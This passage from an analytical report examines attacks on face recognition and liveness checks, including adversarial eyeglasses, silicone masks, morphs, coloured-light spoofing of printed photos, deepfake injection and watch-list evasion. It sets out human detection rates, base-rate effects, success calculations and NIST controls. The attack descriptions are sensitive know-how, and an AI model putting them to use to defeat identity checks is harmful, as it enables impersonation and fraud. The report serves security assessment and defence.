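The new eyeglass frames looked more natural than the old ones, though still less natural than ordinary glasses. They also worked better. When three of the researchers wore them, the networks failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the older method.

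The most natural 14% of the new wearable designs passed as real at least 60% of the time, matching the better half of the ordinary designs. An attacker could choose from these, but the researchers chose the frames they wore by how well the patterns misled the network, so the most natural designs may not have been the most effective.

The participants looked at flat pictures of frames that nobody was wearing. They were also looking for computer-made patterns, which an officer at a gate would not normally do. The study shows how natural the patterns look, but not how often staff would stop someone wearing the frames.

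Researchers report similarity scores and pixel changes that compare a digitally altered photograph with the original, which the operator never sees. These measurements cannot be used to predict whether the operator would notice that the photograph shows the wrong person. That depends on the operator's skill at matching faces and on what other photographs are available.

The number of changed pixels is an even worse guide to what an operator will notice at a gate. A silicone mask changes almost every pixel of the face in the camera image, yet only 13% of the museum visitors mentioned it without prompting. A small piece of tape in the middle of the forehead would change far fewer pixels and attract more attention. People respond to whether a face looks normal, and it can still look normal after a large change.

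### Comparing the experiments

Researchers rarely test different kinds of attack on the same observers, so it is hard to tell which ones people notice most easily. Participants in Liu's projector study compared three attacks, but only by ranking them. The d′ measure allows a rough comparison between separate experiments. Some values in this table are approximate because they are calculated from group percentages.

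| Task | Attacks flagged | Genuine cases flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport officers spotting the wrong person | 86% | 6% | 2.6 |
| Passers-by deciding whether a man wore a silicone mask | 42.5% | 8.6% | 1.2 |
| People on campus deciding whether a photograph was a morph, after tips | 64% | 36% | 0.7 |
| Online participants spotting adversarial frames, 2016 method | 66% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Online participants spotting adversarial frames, newer method | 55% | 39% | 0.4 |

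People were somewhat better at detecting masks than morphs, allowing for false alarms. They flagged only 42.5% of masks, compared with 64% of morphs, but they were also much more likely to call a genuine photograph a morph than to call a real face a mask.

The ranking is uncertain. The passport officers did well partly because the impostors they saw were not close lookalikes, and closer ones would lower their score. The figure for masks combines results from two distances. The researchers told people in all of these tests what to look for, so the table is weak evidence of how staff perform when they are not expecting an attack. Hardly anyone mentioned a silicone mask or a morph unless asked directly.

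### Distance, time and the computer's verdict

People notice masks more easily at close range. When Sanders and colleagues asked viewers directly at 20 metres, only three of 40 identified a silicone mask of their own race, and one of 40 mistook a real face for a mask. At 5 metres, 71% of viewers recognised a silicone mask of another race, but 22.5% also mistook a real face of another race for a mask. The researchers think people may be quicker to suspect a mask when a face is of a less familiar type, which would expose some honest travellers to more suspicion than others.

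The museum visitors sat closer still, at 2 metres, and 13% of them mentioned the mask without prompting, compared with only two of the 82 people at 5 metres. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole improvement to distance, and 13% would still be a poor detection rate for someone checking passports at a desk.

An operator watching a monitor may find a mask even harder to spot. None of the 120 people who saw only photographs mentioned one. Movement in live video could help, but small or blurred pictures would not. Robertson and colleagues describe criminals who wore a silicone mask to impersonate a French minister in video calls and defrauded businesses of 80 million euros before they were stopped.

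Talking to a traveller might give an officer better clues than looking at them. Sanders and colleagues observe that a silicone mask makes smiles and frowns less pronounced and covers the wearer's lips, which makes sounds such as "b", "p" and "m" harder to pronounce. An elderly face with a young person's voice or walk would also be suspicious. They did not test these ideas. An officer can easily ask a few ordinary questions, but a traveller at an automated gate may not have to speak.

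Time pressure makes masks harder to spot. In Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), *More human than human*, people had to tell photographs of masks from photographs of real faces. They were wrong 33% of the time when they had half a second to look, and 20% of the time when they had no limit. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, earlier studies found that people also make more face-matching errors under time pressure and become worse at spotting impostors over a long session. *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk was enough to maintain accuracy.

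At many borders, software compares the faces before an officer does. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that human operators supervise these systems and can override their decisions. In theory, this provides two chances to catch an impostor. If the software missed 10% of impostors, the officer missed 14%, and their mistakes were unrelated, 1.4% would get past both.

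In practice, the software and the officer are likely to make related mistakes. A morph resembles both of the people in it, and a lookalike resembles the person being impersonated, whether software or an officer compares the faces. The software's answer may also influence the officer. If a green light comes on before the officer has compared the faces, disagreeing with it takes some confidence, especially if the officer has seen the system make few obvious mistakes. Robertson, Kramer and White and their colleagues did not give participants a computer's verdict first, so their results may overstate how well staff perform when they work alongside such a system.

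Face-matching software and an officer are most likely to make different mistakes when an attack targets only the software, as adversarial glasses do. The officer's judgement is valuable in these cases, but only if the officer compares the faces and does not just watch for a red light. Asking officers for their decision before showing them the software's is one way to encourage this.

### When attacks are rare

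Attacks are far more common in experiments than at a real border. About half of the photographs that officers checked in White's study showed the wrong person, a third of the pictures in Kramer's campus study were morphs, and everyone in the museum study saw a mask. Almost every traveller at a border is honest, so most of the officers' alarms there would be false, as most PAD alarms are.

Suppose one traveller in 100,000 is an attacker, and staff flag 80% of attackers and 1% of honest travellers. Out of 100,000 travellers, they will flag an average of 0.8 attackers and about 1,000 honest people:

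0.8 / (0.8 + 1,000) ≈ 1 / 1,250

At an airport with 20,000 passengers a day, staff would raise about 200 false alarms a day and catch an attacker roughly once every six days, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to resolve, the false ones would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. For half of the alarms to be real, staff would have to flag fewer than one honest traveller in 100,000.

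The results are much worse with the error rates from the experiments. The next table assumes a million travellers, ten of whom are attackers.

| Assumed performance | Attackers flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of attackers and 1% of honest travellers | 8 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 86% and 6%, as for officers matching faces | 8.6 | 60,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 64% and 36%, as for morphs after tips | 6.4 | 360,000 | 1 in 56,000 |

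Border officers could not stop a third of passengers, or even 6%, on suspicion alone. They would have to be more lenient, and would then miss more attackers than participants did in the experiments. This is a reason to distrust any detection rate from a test in which attacks were common, even if the participants were experienced officers and the attacks were realistic.

Nobody knows how many people travel on other people's passports, and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* gives inadequate records of arrivals as one reason. If the attack rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, about one alarm in 13 or 14 would be real. Staff could reach a rate like that by concentrating on travellers they already had some other reason to check.

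The rarity of attacks also affects what officers learn. At the rate in the example, an officer who checks 300 travellers a day for 220 days a year would meet an attacker about once every 18 months. Nearly every traveller the officer suspected would be honest, and the officer would probably never find out about an attacker who got through. Under those conditions, a sensible person learns to ignore small doubts, such as those raised by a slightly stiff face or an unusual pair of glasses.

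A border agency could send in colleagues with masks or borrowed passports and tell the officers afterwards how they had done. This would give staff the feedback they lack and measure detection under normal working conditions, with real queues and no warning of the test. The agency would also need to record how many honest travellers the same officers stopped, because otherwise it might reward them for suspecting everyone.

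A simple second check makes the alarms more manageable. Suppose staff take fingerprints from everyone they flag, and this clears 99% of the honest travellers but still catches 90% of the attackers. Of the 1,000 honest people in the first example, about 10 would still be flagged, along with an average of 0.72 attackers, so about one in 15 of the remaining alarms would be real. A second officer looking at the same face would probably help less, because a mask or morph that convinces one person is likely to convince another.

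## Threat models for phones, borders, doors and remote checks

The danger of an attack depends partly on where the camera is. A mask that might alarm an officer at a border desk may go unnoticed at an unattended door. A deepfake that works from an attacker's home is useless at a gate unless the attacker can reach the equipment behind the camera. The table compares five typical arrangements, though individual systems vary.

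| Setting | Who controls the camera | Source of the reference | Who sees the face or feed | Attempts | Feasible impersonation | Feasible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed border desk | Border agency | Passport | An officer sees both | Few, at the officer's discretion | Morph, lookalike's passport, very good silicone mask | Ordinary-looking make-up |
| Automated gate with remote staff | Border agency | Passport chip | An officer sees the feeds from several gates | Few, then a desk | As at the desk, plus natural-looking adversarial glasses | Make-up or glasses |
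| Unattended door | Building's owner | Picture enrolled by the owner | Nobody, unless someone reviews a recording | Often many | Masks, glasses, prints or screens if PAD is weak | Useful only if the door checks a block list |
| Phone | The maker secures it, but the holder chooses the light and angle | Face enrolled by the phone's owner | Usually nobody | Few, then a PIN | A mask that passes the phone's own checks | An owner under threat may want the phone to stay locked |
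| Remote account opening | Applicant | Identity document supplied by the applicant | Nobody, or a reviewer | Many, across different services | Injected recording or deepfake, forged document, mask | A banned customer applies again with an altered picture |

### Border desks and gates

An officer at a desk can compare the traveller with the passport photograph. This should stop most attacks that deceive only the software, such as adversarial glasses, but it works less well against morphs, lookalikes and good masks. The border agency controls the camera but relies on a passport office, often in another country, for the reference photograph.

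An officer supervising automated gates may have very little time for each face. In a hypothetical case where one officer watches six gates and each admits a traveller every 20 seconds, 18 people pass every minute, which leaves about 3.3 seconds for each. A second officer would double that to 6.7 seconds. An agency can do the same calculation with its own traffic.

An officer who looked only at travellers whom the software refuses would save time but would never examine the attackers who deceive it, because their attacks raise no alarm. The agency could also pick one traveller in 20 at random for a proper comparison. The officer would then have about one face a minute to check, but would see only 5% of the attackers who got past the software.

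A failed attempt at a border gate is risky for the attacker, because the system sends the traveller to an officer who knows that something went wrong. At an unattended door, the attacker can usually walk away and try again later.

### Doors and the value of a subtle attack

The owner of a building controls both the camera and the reference image, and can photograph employees in person to prevent altered enrolment pictures. The weakness is that nobody is watching the door. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that an attack on an unattended door does not need to be subtle, and designed a deliberately visible one called AdvColor.

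The attacker presents a printed photograph of the target and shines coloured light on it. The print deceives the matcher, and the light is meant to make the PAD network classify the print as a live face. Software searches for suitable strengths of red, green and blue light, using only the PAD network's output of "live" or "spoof".

In ordinary light, a research PAD network accepted 7% of pictures of prints. With the coloured light and camera arranged best for the attack, it accepted 96%, and 88% passed PAD, the image quality check and matching. The light and tripod cost less than $38. However, the researchers photographed the prints with a phone and sent the pictures to the software, so they did not test the attack at a real door.

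Commercial products resisted the attack much better. Two companies' PAD systems accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 pictures that the researchers took under randomly chosen colours of light. One system required a view of the area around the face, which revealed the edges of the paper, and the other often rejected pictures taken in coloured light. An attacker who could tune the colours to a product might succeed more often. Cao and colleagues do not report how often the products accepted the same prints in ordinary light, so it is unclear whether the colours helped.

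They also asked people in industry whether tiny pixel changes or more visible alterations, such as patches and coloured light, were more threatening. Of the respondents, 78% considered the visible attacks more harmful and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All of them said that low equipment cost was a main factor in how threatening an attack is. More than half, including all the managers, also said that companies should not underestimate the subtle attacks.

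The sample was small, and its size is uncertain. Cao and colleagues report 40 participants, but their participant table adds up to 50. Some of their percentages, such as 96% and 24%, are possible with 50 people but not with 40. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and relied on participants' own descriptions of their jobs and knowledge of adversarial attacks. Some worked in fields such as self-driving cars and healthcare.

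The survey may also have favoured AdvColor, the researchers' own attack. Participants saw examples of each attack with a description and its reported performance, and they rated AdvColor the most threatening. Half of the participants said that customers had already reported problems, but the paper describes these as visible attacks in one passage and as adversarial attacks in general in another. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the industry thinks, and it does not measure how often each attack happens.

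At a door that nobody is watching, an attacker gains little by looking normal, apart from being harder to pick out on a recording. This argument does not depend on the survey. It fails at a border desk, where an officer would stop anyone who held up a photograph and a coloured lamp.

### Phones

A phone maker can protect the path from the camera to the matcher, so injecting an image usually requires breaking into the phone first. Someone who steals the phone can still choose the lighting and try a mask in private, but the phone requires a PIN after a few failures.

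The PIN limits how much the face check can protect, because a thief who guesses it or has watched the owner type it does not need to deceive the camera. NIST's current authentication rules, which cover logging in to online services, allow four-character PINs and no more than ten consecutive failures. Ten different guesses give a thief a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. NIST recommends six characters. It also recommends a list of forbidden PINs, because many people choose something like 123456.

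Under the same rules, an authentication app on the phone must ask for the face or PIN again, even if the owner has just unlocked the phone. This protects someone whose phone is snatched while unlocked. It helps less against a thief whose mask has already unlocked the phone.

NIST also points out that a front camera may capture the owner's face while they are using the phone for something else. Because a captured face does not always prove that the owner meant to log in, the service must ask for an explicit action in these cases, such as tapping a button. This prevents some accidental or hidden logins, but it would not protect a sleeping owner from a thief who can tap the button.

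### Opening an account from home

In a remote check, the applicant controls the camera and supplies the reference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon Web Services explain in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) that an attacker who controls the device can easily set up a virtual camera.

Xu and colleagues rate the likelihood of presentation attacks and deepfakes as high, injected recordings as medium, and digital adversarial images as low. The low rating for adversarial images is plausible, since an attacker needs some access to the target model or a good substitute for it. The lower rating for recordings than for deepfakes is harder to explain, because the researchers list the same conditions for both and a recording takes less work to make. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than counts of real attacks.

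Xu and colleagues say a genuine user should show "active participation", which means acting intentionally within a certain time. An attacker who uses a live face swap has to do the same, even though nobody sees their real face.

The researchers consider passive checks of a single image suitable only for low-value transactions with a trusted, secure camera, which an applicant's own phone often is not. For more valuable transactions, they recommend actively testing the scene with the device's sensors, so that the check does not depend only on recognising the flaws of known fakes.

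An attacker with a forged document may not need to fake anything at the camera. They put their own photograph on a fake identity card in the victim's name, then show the camera their ordinary face. The matcher correctly identifies the two pictures as the same person, and PAD correctly classifies that person as live, so only a check of the document can reveal the fraud.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow automated document checks to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents. Instead of relying on a document's appearance, a service can check the digital signature on a passport chip or compare the applicant with a photograph held by the issuing agency.

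An attacker can also repeat a remote attack easily. If they try 200 stolen identities with a 1% success rate, they would open two accounts on average. At a border, a person has to travel to the gate and risk arrest for each attempt.

### Estimating the chance of success

In a simple model, an impersonation at the camera succeeds if the matcher accepts the face, PAD misses the attack and the operator misses it too:

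success = matcher acceptance × PAD miss rate × operator miss rate

The rates in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. They do not describe any real product.

| Attack | Matcher accepts | PAD misses | Operator misses | Success with an operator | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 3% |
| Adversarial glasses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% | 10% |

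The mask gets past the matcher three times as often as the glasses, but the glasses succeed ten times as often overall. The operator stops 70% of the masks that get past the matcher but only 10% of the glasses. An attack can therefore be dangerous even if the matcher usually rejects it.

Attempts also matter. If three attempts with the glasses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

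1 − (1 − 0.09)³ ≈ 25%

For the mask, it is about 2.7%. At an unattended door, five attempts with the glasses would give a 41% chance of getting in.

The operator's task affects the result as much as their skill does. The assumed miss rate of 0.9 is for an operator who only glances at the glasses. Passport officers in the Sydney experiment accepted 14% of false photographs when they compared faces carefully. At that miss rate, the glasses would succeed in 1.4% of attempts. Careful comparison would be much less effective against a mask made to look like the person in the photograph.

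Enrolment attacks need a different calculation. The attacker later shows a live, ordinary face, so PAD has nothing to detect. Suppose an altered photograph has a 50% chance of getting through enrolment. After that, the matcher accepts the attacker 80% of the time and the operator misses the fraud 80% of the time. These rates are also invented:

first use: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%

each later use: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

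The first figure includes the risk that enrolment fails, while the second assumes that it succeeded. The attacker faces the enrolment risk once and can then use the reference for years, but each journey gives the border agency another chance to catch them. If the journeys are independent, the chance of passing five times in a row is about 11%.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the checks fail independently or if each rate already accounts for the results of the earlier checks. An especially good mask may deceive both the software and the operator. In the next example, also invented, one mask in ten is very good, and the average miss rates are still 5% for PAD and 30% for the operator.

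| Masks | PAD misses | Operator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good (10% of masks) | 41% | 84% | 34.4% |
| Others (90% of masks) | 1% | 24% | 0.24% |
| Average | 5% | 30% | 3.7% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 1.5%, which underestimates how often both checks fail. If the matcher accepts 60% of masks of either kind, the overall success rate is 2.2%, not the 0.9% found by multiplying the averages. An attacker with a very good mask succeeds about 21% of the time, and serious attackers are the most likely to buy one.

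Operators who trust the software may also miss more attacks. If a green light raises their miss rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the mask's success rate doubles to 1.8%. Testers should therefore measure the operator on attacks that the software has already passed, with its verdict on the screen.

An agency can calculate an upper limit on an attack's success rate even without knowing how the checks' failures are related. An attack has to get past every check, so it cannot succeed more often than the strictest check misses it. With the invented averages, that limit is 5% for masks and 20% for glasses.

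The outcomes of repeated attempts are also correlated. A pair of glasses that fails once may fail every time, so three attempts could raise the attacker's chance of success only slightly above the original 9%. An attacker who changes the glasses after each failure may get closer to 25%, unless somebody notices the failures first.

### Evading a watch list

Someone trying to evade a watch list wants the system not to recognise them. At a border, they normally also need it to match them to their passport. A disguise that makes a face less like the watch-list photograph usually makes it less like the passport photograph too.

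Suppose a traveller's undisguised face scores 0.62 against a watch-list photograph and 0.60 against their own passport. The passport check requires a score of at least 0.28, while the watch-list search uses a stricter threshold of 0.45 to limit false alarms. If make-up lowers both scores by 0.20, the traveller passes the passport check and the watch-list search finds no match. If it lowers them by 0.35, the gate rejects the passport match and sends the traveller to an officer.

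The agency could close this gap by lowering the watch-list threshold to 0.28, but a long list would then produce too many false candidates. Searching a much shorter list at the lower threshold would be more practical.

A disguise may work better against a camera in a public hall, because no passport check takes place and a failed search raises no alarm. But the wearer has to evade every camera they pass. If make-up defeats each camera independently 90% of the time, the wearer has a 59% chance of passing five cameras without a match. Repeated attempts help an impersonator, who needs to succeed only once.

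An ordinary name check may expose a person who travels under their own name, whatever they do to their face. A false name avoids this but requires a passport the gate will accept, so the traveller must also solve the impersonation problem.

### Current requirements in the United States

NIST's identity-proofing rules cover people who enrol in online services. They do not set limits for border gates or office doors, but they are useful for comparison because they classify proofing by who controls the place and equipment and by whether a trained agent attends. A service controls the location and devices in on-site proofing but not in remote proofing, and either kind may be attended or unattended.

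The rules have three levels of assurance. The lower two allow all of these arrangements, while the highest requires an on-site session with an agent and the collection of a biometric sample. The agent can join by video if the applicant uses a kiosk that the service controls. The agent must take part live while the kiosk collects and checks the evidence and verifies the applicant, and must be able to see everything the applicant does. This is much closer supervision than one officer watching several gates.

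For automatic one-to-one comparison, NIST requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. When a service captures a face remotely, fewer than 7% of impersonation attacks may get past both PAD and the matcher. The 2024 draft had proposed a limit of 15%, according to FaceTec's comments to NIST.

The 7% limit applies to a single attempt. At exactly 7%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 20% of the time. In the invented example, the mask would meet the limit at 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, but the glasses would exceed it at 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A laboratory that tests only prints and masks would not find that the glasses fail. The limit also does not cover evasion.

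The rules set separate requirements for injection. Every remote service that uses face capture or video must look for signs such as a virtual camera or a modified phone, and analyse the submitted media for manipulation. The rules recommend device attestation, in which the device provides signed evidence about itself, but do not require it. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has released criteria for the new rules, including their requirements for injection attack detection.

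NIST requires training and an annual assessment for agents who compare faces. The training must include difficult cases such as twins, relatives and other lookalikes. On-site operators must check the face for unexpected artificial materials. This gives them a direct question to answer, which helped observers in the mask experiments, though it may also cause more false suspicions. On-site agents must also have a discreet way to flag possible fraud, so that they can report a doubt without accusing someone of wearing a mask.

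For video sessions, agents learn to look for delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone. The service must also add unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face, which may make a live face swap fail. But an honest applicant with a slow connection can also produce delays and poor synchronisation, so an agent should not treat these signs as proof of an attack.

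### Which controls to use

The next table lists controls against each main attack and the drawbacks of each control. Most settings need several of these controls, but few need all of them.

| Attack | Most useful control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morph or altered enrolment picture | Photograph the applicant in person | Longer journeys, especially for people in remote areas |
| Lookalike with a stolen passport | Check fingerprints, or use staff who are good at matching faces | More biometric data or more staff time |
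| Print or screen | PAD | Honest users refused, especially in poor light |
| Silicone mask | Better sensors, close inspection and a short conversation | Equipment and delay |
| Adversarial glasses or hat | Ask the person to remove it, and have an officer compare the faces | Delay and difficulty for people who need the item |
| Projected or coloured light | Control the lighting around the camera | Building work and less flexibility |
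| Injected image | Signed captures and device checks | Some older or modified devices no longer work |
| Forged document | Check the chip's signature or the issuer's records | Exclusion of people without suitable documents, or more data sharing |
| Repeated attempts | Limit attempts and investigate failures | Honest users locked out |
| Watch-list evasion | Search more than one image and review likely matches | More surveillance and false alarms |

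A border agency should have officers compare faces to catch attacks that fool only the software, but against morphs, securing enrolment helps more than adding another officer at the gate. A building owner who cannot pay for a guard can limit attempts, require a card or PIN as well, and inspect the camera for tampering. An online bank needs to protect the capture and check the document's source before it spends much on a better matcher.

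Some controls reject people whom the service should accept. At the maximum false non-match rate NIST allows, 1%, a service with 100,000 honest applicants could fail to match 1,000 of them, and PAD would refuse others. Handling those 1,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take staff 250 hours. NIST also requires that error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25% above the overall rate. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, for example, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%.

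Controls that use more evidence can also reduce applicants' privacy. NIST requires services to get explicit consent for biometrics and publish a policy for deleting them. Services that record video sessions need consent for that too. At the highest level, the service must keep a biometric sample to help people recover accounts and to resolve disputes about who enrolled. Stored samples make later fraud easier to investigate, but they are sensitive data that the service must protect.

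NIST also calls for human review when a service searches its existing customers for a new applicant's face to find duplicate accounts. No more than 1 search in 1,000 may produce a false match, and the service cannot refuse an applicant because of a match alone, since the match might be a twin. With 100,000 new applicants, a system that meets the limit could still send up to 100 innocent people for review.

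People who fail the face check need another way to enrol, and an attacker may fail deliberately to reach a less careful agent or a weaker check. NIST therefore requires the different routes to provide comparable assurance overall. At the middle assurance level, one permitted alternative is a code sent to a verified postal address, which is valid for up to 21 days if the address is in the contiguous United States. An attacker would find it hard to exploit thousands of stolen identities this way, but a relative who opens the victim's post could enrol without showing a face. NIST recommends other methods or extra protection where that risk is high.
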